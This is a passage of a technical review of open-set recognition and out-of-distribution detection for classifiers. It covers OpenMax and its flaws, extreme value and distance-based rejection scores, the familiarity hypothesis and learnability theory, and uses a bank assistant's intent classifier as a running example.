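5. Add up everything that step 4 removed. The sum becomes the score for "unknown", so the total of all the scores stays the same.
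6. Apply softmax to the known scores and the unknown score together. Reject the input if "unknown" has the largest probability, or if the largest probability is below a threshold ε.

The tail in step 2 is small. In the example Bendale and Boult give with their released code, the network classified 1,224 of a class's 1,300 training images correctly, and the fit uses the outermost 1.6% of those 1,224. The factor (α − i)/α in step 3 makes the revision smaller for lower-ranked classes, because Bendale and Boult expect distance to be informative only for the top few. With α = 10, the top class can lose up to 90% of its score and the tenth loses nothing.

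Suppose a network with three classes gives an input the scores 6, 4 and 2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which strongly favor the first class. But the input lies far from that class's mean, and the three CDF values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. With α = 3, the rank factors are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

| Class | Score | F(d) | Weight ω | Revised score | Amount removed | OpenMax probability |
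|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| Rank 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Rank 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Unknown | | | | 4.4 | | 0.65 |

OpenMax rejects the input. The revision also puts the second class ahead of the first, from 0.12 to 0.20. Bendale and Boult note that this happens often, so OpenMax can change which known class ranks first as well as whether the system rejects the input.

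### A misprint in the algorithm

The line that defines the weight, line 3 of the paper's second algorithm, does not match this description. It has

ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × exp(−(‖x − τ‖/λ)^κ).

The exponential by itself is the survival function, 1 − F, which is near 1 for short distances and near 0 for long ones. Typical members of a class would therefore lose most of their top score, while remote inputs would keep theirs. The line also omits the class mean. Bendale and Boult's text, however, describes the Weibull CDF of the distance between the input and the mean, and their released code agrees, multiplying each score by one minus the product of the rank factor and the Weibull score. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) describes the method the same way, and *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) uses weights that are small for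 outliers.

The difference reverses the result. The next table compares the far input from the example with a near input that has the same scores but a CDF value of 0.05 for the top class.

| Version of the weight | Far input | Near input |
|---|---|---|
| With the CDF | Unknown, 0.65 | Top class, 0.91 |
| As printed | Top class, 0.87 | Unknown, 0.61 |

### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network that labels about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Their test set of 80,000 images combined the 50,000 validation images from the network's 1,000 known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 classes that ImageNet's organizers had dropped after an earlier edition, and 15,000 fooling images. They report an F-measure of 0.595 for OpenMax and 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activation vectors.

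OpenMax's lead over softmax is smaller. The paper reports that OpenMax correctly classified nearly 4.3% more of the whole test set (3,450 images) than softmax with its best threshold, and 12.3% more (9,847 images) than the unmodified network. The gap in F-measure is narrower, and the paper plots both methods on an axis that runs only from 0.56 to 0.60.

Half of the unknown images in this test were fooling images, and OpenMax handled those best. One fooling image for "baseball" got a probability of 1.0 for that class from softmax and 0.00 from OpenMax. A photograph of rocks, which the network also labeled "baseball", got 0.15 from softmax and 0.17 from OpenMax. Most of the gain may therefore come from artificial images that activate one class without activating related ones. A bank's assistant receives ordinary requests, so the photographs from dropped classes are a better analogy for its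 unknown inputs.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Bendale and Boult present a theorem that, in a network using OpenMax in place of softmax, a threshold on the probability of "unknown" "manages open space risk as measured in the AV feature space", where AV stands for activation vector. Their proof starts from the fact that the Weibull CDF rises with distance from a class mean, so one minus the CDF falls with distance and can serve as a compact abating probability. They then apply their earlier result that weighted sums of such functions can limit open space risk.

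The theorem applies to activation vectors, not to inputs or to the encoder's feature space. If the network maps a meaningless image or sentence to a point near a class mean, OpenMax accepts it, and the theorem still holds. Movement in many directions of feature space does not change the final layer's output, so a request could lie arbitrarily far from every training request there and still have the same activation vector as one of them.

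The proof also relies on an unstated condition. The result on weighted sums requires nonnegative weights, but in OpenMax the weights are the network's scores, which can be negative. Multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it, so the "removed" amount is negative and lowers the score for "unknown".

The assistant's scores for "what's the weather" were −4, −7 and −6, and softmax gave "report lost card" a probability of 0.84. Suppose the request is so far from all three means that every CDF value is 1, which should be the clearest case for rejection. With α = 3, the revised scores are −1.33, −7 and −4, and the unknown score is −4.67. OpenMax then gives "report lost card" a probability of 0.90 and "unknown" 0.03, so it is more confident in the wrong label than softmax was. If all three scores fall further together, the probability of "report lost card" approaches 1, so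 the accepted region is unbounded in that direction, even in activation space.

Adding 10 to all three scores, and to the training examples' scores, changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the Euclidean distances to the means, but it changes OpenMax's probability for "unknown" to 0.83. Softmax training does not determine this constant, so OpenMax's decision partly depends on an arbitrary number. The problem probably doesn't show on ImageNet, because the ten highest of 1,000 scores are usually positive, but it is more likely to affect an assistant with a handful of intents. One possible remedy is to subtract the input's lowest score from all its scores before step 4, which gives "unknown" a probability of 0.65 in this example.

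### One mean and twenty distances

OpenMax represents each class by a single point, its mean. If the members of a class form two clusters, the mean may fall in the empty space between them. With training examples at −5 and 5 on a line, the mean is 0, and an unknown input at 0 would count as more typical of the class than any training example. Bendale and Boult acknowledge the simplification and suggest several means per class as future work. They argue that a single mean is still reasonable for activation vectors. A shark photographed from the side and one with its jaws open look very different, but a network that has learned to recognize sharks from any view should produce a similar pattern of scores across related classes for both. This argument depends on how well the network has learned its classes, and it is weaker for categories that developers have assembled from unlike things.

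The tail size of 20 is harder to defend. Bendale and Boult found that with larger tails, the method rejected more unknown and fooling images but also more known ones, and the F-measure fell beyond 20. They chose the tail size, α and ε using a sample of open-set images, so tuning the method requires some open-set examples even though fitting the Weibull distributions does not.

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, found that the best tail sizes ranged from 250 to 1,000, with no clear pattern across datasets or training methods, and concluded that every new application needs its own tuning. They also had to multiply the training distances by 1.5 to 2.3 before fitting. They suspect this was necessary because OpenMax takes its distances from the same examples that trained the network. A network fits those examples closely,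 so they lie nearer to the class mean than new members of the class will, and a Weibull fitted to them is likely to reject genuine members.

Bisgin and colleagues' version also differs from the original in using cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In their supplement, Bendale and Boult warn that cosine distance lacks the compact abating property, because two vectors can point the same way and still be far apart. They used a combination of cosine and Euclidean distance, which performed slightly better than either alone. The theorem therefore does not cover every method called OpenMax.

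The curve that OpenMax fits also doesn't match the extreme value theorem. Jain and colleagues had a reason to use a Weibull, because they fitted the lowest of a set of scores with a lower limit. Distances have a lower limit too, but OpenMax fits the largest ones, using a curve that starts at a minimum τ and has no upper limit. For maxima with an upper limit, the theorem gives a different curve, which reaches 1 at that limit. And since OpenMax uses the 20 largest values from one set, not the maxima of many batches, the companion theorem and the generalized Pareto distribution would be the natural choice. Vignotto and Engelke make this last criticism of the Extreme Value Machine.

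The mismatch may do little harm in practice. At κ = 1 the Weibull curve is an exponential, which is also the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0, so the two can be close. But OpenMax's curve is a convenient approximation whose shape the theorem does not guarantee.

### The statisticians' alternatives

The statisticians Vignotto and Engelke propose two classifiers that apply extreme value theory more strictly. Both treat all known classes as one group and use no distances between classes.

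The GPD classifier tests whether a new input could have come from the distribution that produced the training data. If it could, then with enough data some training examples would lie arbitrarily close to it, and the number within a small distance δ would grow in proportion to δ^p, where p is the number of dimensions. If the input lies outside the known data, its nearest neighbours all sit at about the same distance, just beyond the gap. The test statistic is

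ξ̂ = the average of ln(dᵢ/dₖ₊₁) over the k nearest training examples,

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest. As the training data grow, ξ̂ approaches −1/p for an input among the known data and 0 for one outside them. Take two dimensions, where the value for a known input should be near −0.5. If the four nearest distances are 0.20, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.40, then ξ̂ with k = 3 is −0.39. With distances of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, it is −0.04.

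An input that passes this test may still lie in a region where known data are possible but very rare. The classifier therefore also estimates how large a ball around the input must be to contain a share 1/n of the known data, where n is the number of training examples, and rejects the input if the ball is too large.

The GEV classifier is simpler than the GPD classifier. It finds each training example's distance to its nearest neighbour and fits the theorem's Weibull distribution to the negatives of these distances. It rejects a new input if the probability of a known input having a nearest-neighbour distance at least as large as the new input's is below a threshold, such as 5%. That threshold is the rate at which the classifier should reject known inputs, so a developer can set it without examples of unknown inputs. The GPD classifier sets its thresholds in a similar way, by treating each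 training example in turn as new.

Vignotto and Engelke built a two-dimensional test with three known classes and one unknown class. The unknown class was well separated from the known ones, but it was closer to one of them than the other known classes were. The Extreme Value Machine reached an AUROC of 0.853, the GPD classifier 0.997 and the GEV classifier 0.999. The test was designed to expose the Extreme Value Machine's weakness, and the differences were smaller on real data. On handwritten letters, with 15 known classes and up to 11 unknown ones, the GPD classifier did best and the GEV classifier was competitive with the Extreme Value Machine. On medical records, with healthy patients as the known class and patients with thyroid disease as the unknown, the AUROC was 0.931 for the GPD classifier, 0.912 for a one-class SVM and 0.897 for the GEV classifier. The SVM had an advantage because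 it was tuned on both groups.

These datasets had 2, 16 and 21 features. In 768 dimensions, the GPD classifier would have to distinguish −1/768, or about −0.0013, from 0. Multiplying by the dimension p, as Vignotto and Engelke do, restores the scale, but the nearest neighbours of a known input would still all lie at almost the same distance from it, as they do for an unknown input. Sentence vectors probably occupy far fewer than 768 dimensions, which would help, but experiments would be needed to measure how much.

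### MetaMax and the large-scale comparisons

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) keeps OpenMax's final steps but drops the class means. It returns to meta-recognition and fits each class's Weibull to the non-match scores, which are the scores that the class's training examples get for all the other classes. With K classes, each training example supplies K − 1 values for the fit instead of a single distance. At test time, the method leaves the top class's score unchanged and builds the "unknown" score only from the classes below it.

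In tests on the CIFAR-10 images, with six known and four unknown classes, the F1 score was 0.711 for MetaMax, 0.669 for OpenMax and 0.547 for softmax. Varying the number of extreme scores in the fit from 2 to 30 changed F1 by less than 0.001, which removes one of the main practical complaints against OpenMax. MetaMax also led on the three other datasets and with two other networks. The softmax baseline was weak. Its curve for detecting unknown inputs lies on the line for random guessing, so Lyu and colleagues evidently did not give it a rejection threshold. They also print the same exponential as OpenMax's faulty line 3, with a score in place of the distance, and it is hard to tell whether their experiments used that formula or the CDF.

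Bisgin and colleagues ran a fuller comparison, dividing ImageNet's classes into known and unknown in several ways. In their easiest test for rejection, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones are things like vehicles, devices and food. In their hardest, both come from the same broad categories. The table gives the share of known images that each method labeled correctly when it accepted 1% or 10% of the unknown ones. Each method used a network trained only on the known classes.

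| Method | Unrelated unknowns, 1% accepted | Unrelated unknowns, 10% accepted | Similar unknowns, 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Largest logit | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| OpenMax | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Extreme Value Machine | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

OpenMax clearly improves on softmax confidence when the unknown images are unrelated to the known ones. Using the largest logit does about as well, and better at the looser setting. When the unknown classes are similar to the known ones, the four methods are within 0.03 of each other. Bendale and Boult predicted this weakness, writing that an unknown species of shark might produce an activation vector too close to that of a known species for OpenMax to reject it, which is why step 6 also has a threshold on uncertainty. "Can my son get a card" is hard for the bank's assistant to reject for the same reason.

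OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine also had an advantage in this test because Bisgin and colleagues tuned them on sample images from outside the known classes, whereas softmax confidence and the largest logit have nothing to tune. The best results on unrelated unknowns came from combining OpenMax with a network trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given such samples. When that network accepted 0.1% of the unknown images, it correctly labeled 36% of the known images with OpenMax and 17% with softmax confidence.

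The choice of measure affects how the methods rank. On unrelated unknowns, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.969 and OpenMax 0.920, but OpenMax was ahead when only 1% of the unknown images were accepted as known. Bisgin and colleagues discourage using AUROC for this reason. *COSTARR* (2025) comes closer to real use by choosing each method's threshold on one collection of unknown images and then testing it unchanged on others.

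Boult's laboratory has meanwhile tried a different kind of statistics in *GHOST*, which models the features of each class with normal distributions. These describe the centre and spread of a class but make no special provision for its tail. *GHOST* achieved statistically significant improvements over earlier methods on several ImageNet networks and four collections of unknown images, which is some evidence that rejection does not need a separate model of the extremes.

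## The case that a good classifier already knows when to reject

Bendale and Boult built OpenMax because softmax cannot give every class a low probability at once. Other researchers accept that point but doubt that OpenMax's extra step is necessary. They recommend training the most accurate classifier possible and rejecting inputs when a score it already computes falls below a threshold. According to Sun and Dong's *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), researchers have gradually abandoned extreme value scores because of the computation they require, while simple thresholds on softmax confidence remain widely used.

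### Softmax confidence as a ranking

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 91%. That is far too high as a probability, but real digits usually got even higher confidence, so a threshold could still separate most digits from noise, with an AUROC of 0.90. A detector only needs known inputs to score higher than unknown ones, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

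Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested speech and text. Their text classifiers were small, mostly averages of word vectors or a single layer on top of word counts.

| Known inputs | Unknown inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| News stories on 40 subjects | News stories on 12 other subjects | 0.95 |
| News stories on 6 subjects | News stories on 2 other subjects | 0.92 |
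| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text, labeled by part of speech | Tweets | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text, labeled by part of speech | Weblogs | 0.61 |

Only the news stories and newsgroup posts test new classes, while the other rows measure background shift. The newsgroup result is the weakest of the three new-class results. Five years later, softmax confidence was still a hard-to-beat general-purpose baseline, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

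### Temperature, maximum logit and energy

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved the baseline with a method called ODIN. It divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

S = exp(z_max/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

The network trains with T = 1, but Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 afterwards and used 1,000 in their main example. When T is much larger than the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, which gives

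S ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T),

where K is the number of classes and z̄ is the mean logit. Every input then scores close to 1/K, but the ranking depends on how far the top logit stands above the average. At T = 1 it depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and its closest rivals.

ODIN's other step changes every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the score. Liang and colleagues expected this to raise the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones. With both steps, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from another image collection. With a different network, it fell from 38.9% to 23.4% on the same test. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the pixel change on 1,000 images from each unknown collection, although they found that which images they used mattered little. A sentence has no pixels to adjust,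 so only the temperature carries over directly to text.

The maximum logit is simply z_max, with no softmax at all. The energy score, which dates from 2020, is ln Σ exp(zⱼ) at a temperature of 1. ("Energy" itself is the negative of this, so known inputs have low energy.) The two are closely related, because taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

energy score = z_max − ln(softmax confidence).

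For the scores (6, 4, 2), the exponentials are 403.4, 54.6 and 7.4, which add up to 465.4. Softmax confidence is 403.4/465.4, or 0.87, and the energy score is ln 465.4, or 6.14. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln K, and by almost nothing when the classifier is confident. The table also includes the two requests from the bank's assistant.

| Input | Logits | Softmax confidence | Top logit minus mean | Maximum logit | Energy score |
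|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the OpenMax example | 6, 4, 2 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 6 | 6.14 |
| "my card's gone" | 4, 3, −1 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 4 | 4.32 |
| "what's the weather" | −4, −7, −6 | 0.84 | 1.67 | −4 | −3.83 |

Softmax confidence wrongly ranks the weather request above the lost card request. The other three scores rank the lost card request higher, and a threshold of 0 on the maximum logit would accept it and reject the weather request.

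These numbers, however, make the maximum logit look better than it is, because they depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax training does not determine. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reports that in networks trained from small random weights with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the weights for each feature summed to almost zero across the classes. The logits of any input therefore add up to nearly the same constant, so a network trained this way would not give the weather request three very negative scores. With logits centred on zero, "my card's gone" becomes (2, 1, −3) and "what's the weather" becomes (1.67, −1.33, −0.33). The maximum logit still ranks them correctly, but by a margin of 0.33 instead of 8. It also ranks all inputs exactly as temperature scaling does at a very large T, since the mean logit no longer varies.

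The input with scores (6, 4, 2) shows how this view differs from Scheirer and Boult's. OpenMax rejected it because it lay far from the mean of its class, but its maximum logit is well above that of a genuine report of a lost card. A threshold on the maximum logit gives each class an infinite half-space, with an open space risk close to 1. Defenders of the maximum logit have to show that a good encoder rarely maps unknown inputs to the far parts of that region.

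### Scores based on distance

Two other common scores ignore the logits and use the feature vector h. The Mahalanobis method, from 2018, computes the mean μₖ of each class's training vectors and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how vectors spread around their class means. Its score is the smallest value over the classes of

(h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ),

and a high value suggests an unknown input. Suppose that vectors typically vary by 2 along one axis and by 0.5 along another. An input that lies 2 from the mean along the first axis gets a distance of 1, while one that lies 2 away along the second gets 16.

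The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to its k-th closest training vector, often after rescaling all vectors to length 1. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class, so it can handle a class with two separate clusters. Without that rescaling, a threshold on either distance bounds the accepted region, so both scores resemble OpenMax more than the maximum logit. Both rely on distances in feature space being meaningful, and whether this holds for sentence vectors is a separate question.

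### Accuracy and rejection

The strongest evidence for relying on a good classifier comes from Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021). In *Open-Set Recognition*, they report a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. To test whether a very accurate classifier specializes in its known classes and handles new ones badly, they trained a small network on the standard open-set benchmarks of the time. They used three training methods, including ordinary softmax training, and five random divisions of the classes for each dataset.

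That figure pools all the datasets, so part of it probably reflects the datasets themselves. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from other digits, while both tasks are hard with small photographs of varied objects. Vaze and colleagues also held the dataset fixed, comparing ready-made networks of several designs on ImageNet with 1,000 known classes and two sets of 1,000 unknown ones. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Among networks of one family, ResNets, it was at least 0.99 on both sets. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the unknown classes.

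They also improved a single classifier step by step on TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, and used the maximum logit as the score.

| Training | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, basic settings | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
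| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Gradual start to training and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Over the whole series, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93, but they did not rise in proportion. The first improvement added 13 points of accuracy and 5 of AUROC, while the fifth row added about 2 and 5. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, probably helps rejection separately from any gain in accuracy.

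The published baseline for this task was an AUROC of 0.577, which Vaze and colleagues traced to an earlier study that had trained its networks for only 30 passes through the data. With the full training recipe, softmax confidence reached 0.827 and the maximum logit 0.830, so nearly all the gain came from training rather than from changing the score. The score mattered more on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence reached 0.901 there and the maximum logit 0.936, against a published baseline of 0.677. The improved maximum-logit baseline beat the best earlier results on four of six benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues gave the leading specialized method the same training, its average AUROC was almost identical to the baseline's. Much of the reported improvement over softmax therefore came from comparing new methods with a badly trained softmax network.

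Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. One appeals to calibration. A calibrated classifier is right, for example, on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. A better classifier should be better calibrated, and low confidence would then point to unknown inputs. But calibration concerns inputs from known classes, so it doesn't determine how confident a classifier will be on inputs from other classes.

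The other explanation is that the training loss affects the length of h. The loss for one example is −z_c + ln Σ exp(zⱼ), where c is the correct class. Take two classes, logits of (2, 0), and a final layer without offsets, so that doubling the length of h doubles both logits. If the first class is correct, doubling h cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. If the second is correct, it raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of easy examples and shortens those of hard ones. Unknown inputs resemble hard examples, so their vectors stay short and their logits small. In these experiments, the length of h alone was a surprisingly good rejection score, but softmax discards most of the information about length.

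### Harder unknowns

Vaze and colleagues thought the standard benchmarks were too easy. One of them trains on vehicles such as airplanes and ships and then tests on bees, porcupines and babies, so a network could succeed by detecting low-level differences between the pictures. They built a harder suite, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which the known and unknown classes are both bird species, both car models or both aircraft types. For birds, they used 312 labeled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, to sort the unknown species by their similarity to the known ones.

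The maximum logit again did about as well as the specialized method, but both did worse when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. For easy and hard unknown classes, the maximum logit's AUROC was 0.883 and 0.793 on birds, 0.907 and 0.823 on aircraft, and 0.787 and 0.728 on ImageNet. Although the bird classifier was 86% accurate, the maximum logit was higher for the unknown bird in about one in five pairs of a known bird and a hard unknown one.

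Raising the number of unknown classes on ImageNet from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 points, a tenth of the difference between the easy and hard sets. This is further evidence against openness as a measure of difficulty.

### The absence of familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer suggest why the maximum logit works. Under their familiarity hypothesis, a network rejects new objects mainly because it fails to find features it has learned, not because it finds new ones. A network trained on dogs and trains learns detectors for fur and rails. A sofa activates few of these, so no class gets a high score. The network may have no detector for anything specific to sofas.

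In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class activated about ten features above a chosen level, while an image from one of the other four classes activated about six.

They then tested which features account for the drop in the logits. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others. To find the features that respond to an object and not its background, they blurred the object in each picture and recorded which activations changed. They then divided the drop in the maximum logit among four groups of features, according to whether blurring lowered or raised the activation and whether the feature counted for or against the class. For the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally signal the presence of the class accounted for 6.23 of the drop. Features that respond to something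 missing from the picture and count against the class added 1.11, and the other two groups together added only 0.18. If novelty explained the drop, features that respond to something present in the picture and count against the class should account for a large share of it, but they accounted for only 0.13.

Across all 857 unknown images, nearly all the variation in the score came from features that signal the presence of the class. In the unknown images that the network scored as most familiar, these features were even more active than in a typical known image. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) introduces the term "familiarity trap" for such cases, in which a network confidently misclassifies a new category as a similar known one.

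Dietterich and Guyer then derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.883 against 0.597, and on the harder ImageNet test 0.732 against 0.515.
- Hiding part of a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects cut AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
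- Extra classes in training should help, because they lead the network to learn more features. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others to the training raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten known logits.

The hypothesis also implies that some failures cannot be fixed by changing the threshold. If a picture contains a familiar object and a new one, the familiar object produces a high logit and the classifier misses the new one. Dietterich and Guyer suggest scoring each object separately. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts from the same hypothesis and adds a score for new features, because detection fails when an encoder has not learned to represent what is new in the input.

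The evidence comes from moderately sized image networks, and the object-blurring method misses features that respond to an object's outline. Still, the hypothesis explains the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found without assuming that accuracy itself improves rejection. A network that has learned more detailed features classifies better and also has more features that an unknown input can fail to activate.

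### New classes and new styles

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, tested whether methods from open-set recognition and OOD detection work on each other's benchmarks. They combined three ways of training with a range of scores and ran them on six OOD collections and four open-set benchmarks. Methods that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do well on the other. The maximum logit and the energy score performed most consistently, with average AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.926 for an ordinary network, compared with 0.916 for softmax confidence. The formula implies that the maximum logit and energy score will perform similarly when most inputs get a confident label. ODIN averaged 0.886, and its results depended heavily on its settings.

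Training on sample outliers scored highest on the small OOD benchmarks, averaging about 0.99, but did worse than ordinary training on ImageNet-sized ones. Wang and colleagues found that the sample outliers closely resembled the small benchmarks' test images.

They then built large tests that separate new classes from changes in how known classes look. This changes how the scores compare.

| Test for an ordinarily trained network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit |
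|---|---|---|
| New bird species, easy | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| New bird species, hard | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| Known ImageNet classes in noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded photographs | 0.646 | 0.679 |
| Known ImageNet classes in artworks | 0.805 | 0.867 |

The two scores perform almost equally on new classes. The maximum logit is better at flagging known classes that look different, which could be a disadvantage for an assistant because the score may reject more valid requests written in slang. However, Dietterich and Guyer found that the maximum logit led by one to three points on new ImageNet classes, so its advantage there seems to vary with the network.

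Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy and OOD detection were positively correlated on small datasets but negatively correlated on large ones. Differences in image style may explain some of this, because a classifier that learns to recognize a drawing of a dog becomes more accurate but also less likely to flag the drawing as OOD. They therefore introduced a measure that counts an accepted input as correct if its label is right and a rejected input as correct if its label would have been wrong. Averaged over thresholds, softmax confidence scored 0.661, the maximum logit 0.658 and the energy score 0.655.

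Mixup is a clearer exception. It trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. In Wang and colleagues' tests it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC on the OOD collections fell from 0.944 to 0.866. Wang and colleagues think that blended labels limit the size of the largest activations. A training method can therefore improve accuracy and weaken the signal that a particular rejection score relies on, although on the open-set benchmarks the maximum logit did slightly better with Mixup.

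### Features at the end of training

Later work found that accurate classifiers develop a regular pattern called neural collapse when training continues until the loss approaches its minimum. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point, the final layer's weights line up with these points, and the classes spread out at equal angles. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three classes lie 120 degrees apart.

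Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, study classifiers in which some classes have outputs in the final layer but no training examples. They prove that the known classes still form the regular pattern, and that the empty classes' weight vectors merge into one, at right angles to those of the known classes. For a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, they also prove that the offset subtracted from each empty class's score grows without limit as the loss approaches its minimum. Since every vector in their analysis has length 1, the scores of the empty classes fall towards minus infinity for every input. A spare "unknown" output trained without examples would therefore never be chosen. Li and colleagues note that such placeholders have improved open-set results in practice, so the benefit must come from something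 other than reaching this minimum.

The theorem shows that a perfectly fitted classifier groups its training examples into tight, widely separated classes. It does not determine where an unknown input lands, so a new class could still fall on top of a known one. It also fixes the length of every feature vector, which leaves out the signal that Vaze and colleagues found most useful.

Xu and Kao (2025), in *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition*, give a simple example of what accuracy doesn't measure. One of their networks learned to separate blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by color alone. Another also had to recognize red circles, so it had to learn shape. Their accuracies were 100% and 99.5%. On new combinations, such as green rectangles and pink ellipses, the second network separated unknown from known images as well as the first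 or better. These are toy images and tiny networks, but the result agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with extra classes. Learning a greater variety of features helps a network reject unknown images, and accuracy indicates that variety only when the task requires it.

### What the view predicts for text

If this view is right, a stronger language encoder should be enough to make an assistant reject well. Pretraining on large amounts of general text gives an encoder features for far more topics than any list of intents requires, much as the 80 extra classes did for images. Fine-tuning it on the supported intents should then improve both accuracy and rejection. A threshold on the softmax confidence or maximum logit should be enough to reject unsupported requests, without a Weibull fit or a class of "other" requests. The pretraining text also covers most unsupported topics, just as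 the vision transformer's pretraining data included some of the unknown classes. For example, the bank's classifier has no intent for "What's the weather", but its encoder was pretrained on text about weather.

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that "What's the weather" should be easy to reject and "Can my son get a card" hard, because only the second contains a familiar feature, the word "card". Very short requests, such as "it's gone", and unusually worded ones should be wrongly rejected, as blurred images were, because they contain little that the classifier's features respond to. A supported request joined to an unsupported one should be accepted as supported. A better encoder could learn to distinguish "get a card" from "block my card", but only if training on the supported intents preserves that difference, and critics argue that a score for telling known classes apart does not guarantee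 this.

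## The case that rejection needs assumptions about the unknown

Labeled examples of the supported intents contain no information about what else customers will ask. Critics argue that a better encoder doesn't supply this information, because the same training data are compatible with many different unknown classes, which can require opposite decisions on the same input.

Suppose one in ten supported requests to the bank's assistant reads "I need a new card" and comes from someone who has lost the old one, and the training data are plentiful enough to show this frequency exactly. If the unsupported requests all concern the weather, the assistant should treat the sentence as a report of a lost card. But suppose half of all requests are unsupported, and four in ten of those come from customers who want a second card and write the same words. Accepting the sentence then causes errors on 20% of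 all requests, while rejecting it causes errors on 5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so a classifier trained on them makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one.

### A definition of learnable rejection

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard theory of when training on examples is guaranteed to work. For ordinary classification, the guarantee holds for every data distribution, as long as the family of classifiers is not too flexible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to inputs from unknown classes.

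Let R_in(h) be the average loss of a classifier h on known inputs and R_out(h) its average loss on unknown ones. If a share u of the inputs in use is unknown, the overall risk is

R_u(h) = (1 − u) R_in(h) + u R_out(h).

An algorithm A receives a set S of n training examples, all from known classes, and outputs a classifier A(S) from a family H. Rejection is learnable if the expected gap

E[R_u(A(S)) − inf R_u(h)]

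shrinks to zero as n grows, where inf R_u(h) is the lowest risk that classifiers in H can approach. A single ceiling on the gap, which depends only on n, must hold for every pair of known and unknown distributions in some specified collection. It must also hold for every u, because nobody knows in advance how many inputs will be unknown.

This definition leads quickly to a necessary condition. Since A never receives unknown examples, its output cannot depend on u. Plotted against u, the expected risk of A(S) is therefore a straight line, from its error on known inputs at u = 0 to its error on unknown inputs at u = 1. If that line approaches the lowest possible risk at every u, then the lowest possible risk must also be a straight line:

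inf R_u(h) = (1 − u) inf R_in(h) + u inf R_out(h).

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. It requires a single classifier to come close to the best possible result on known inputs and on unknown inputs at the same time.

### Why overlap rules out learning

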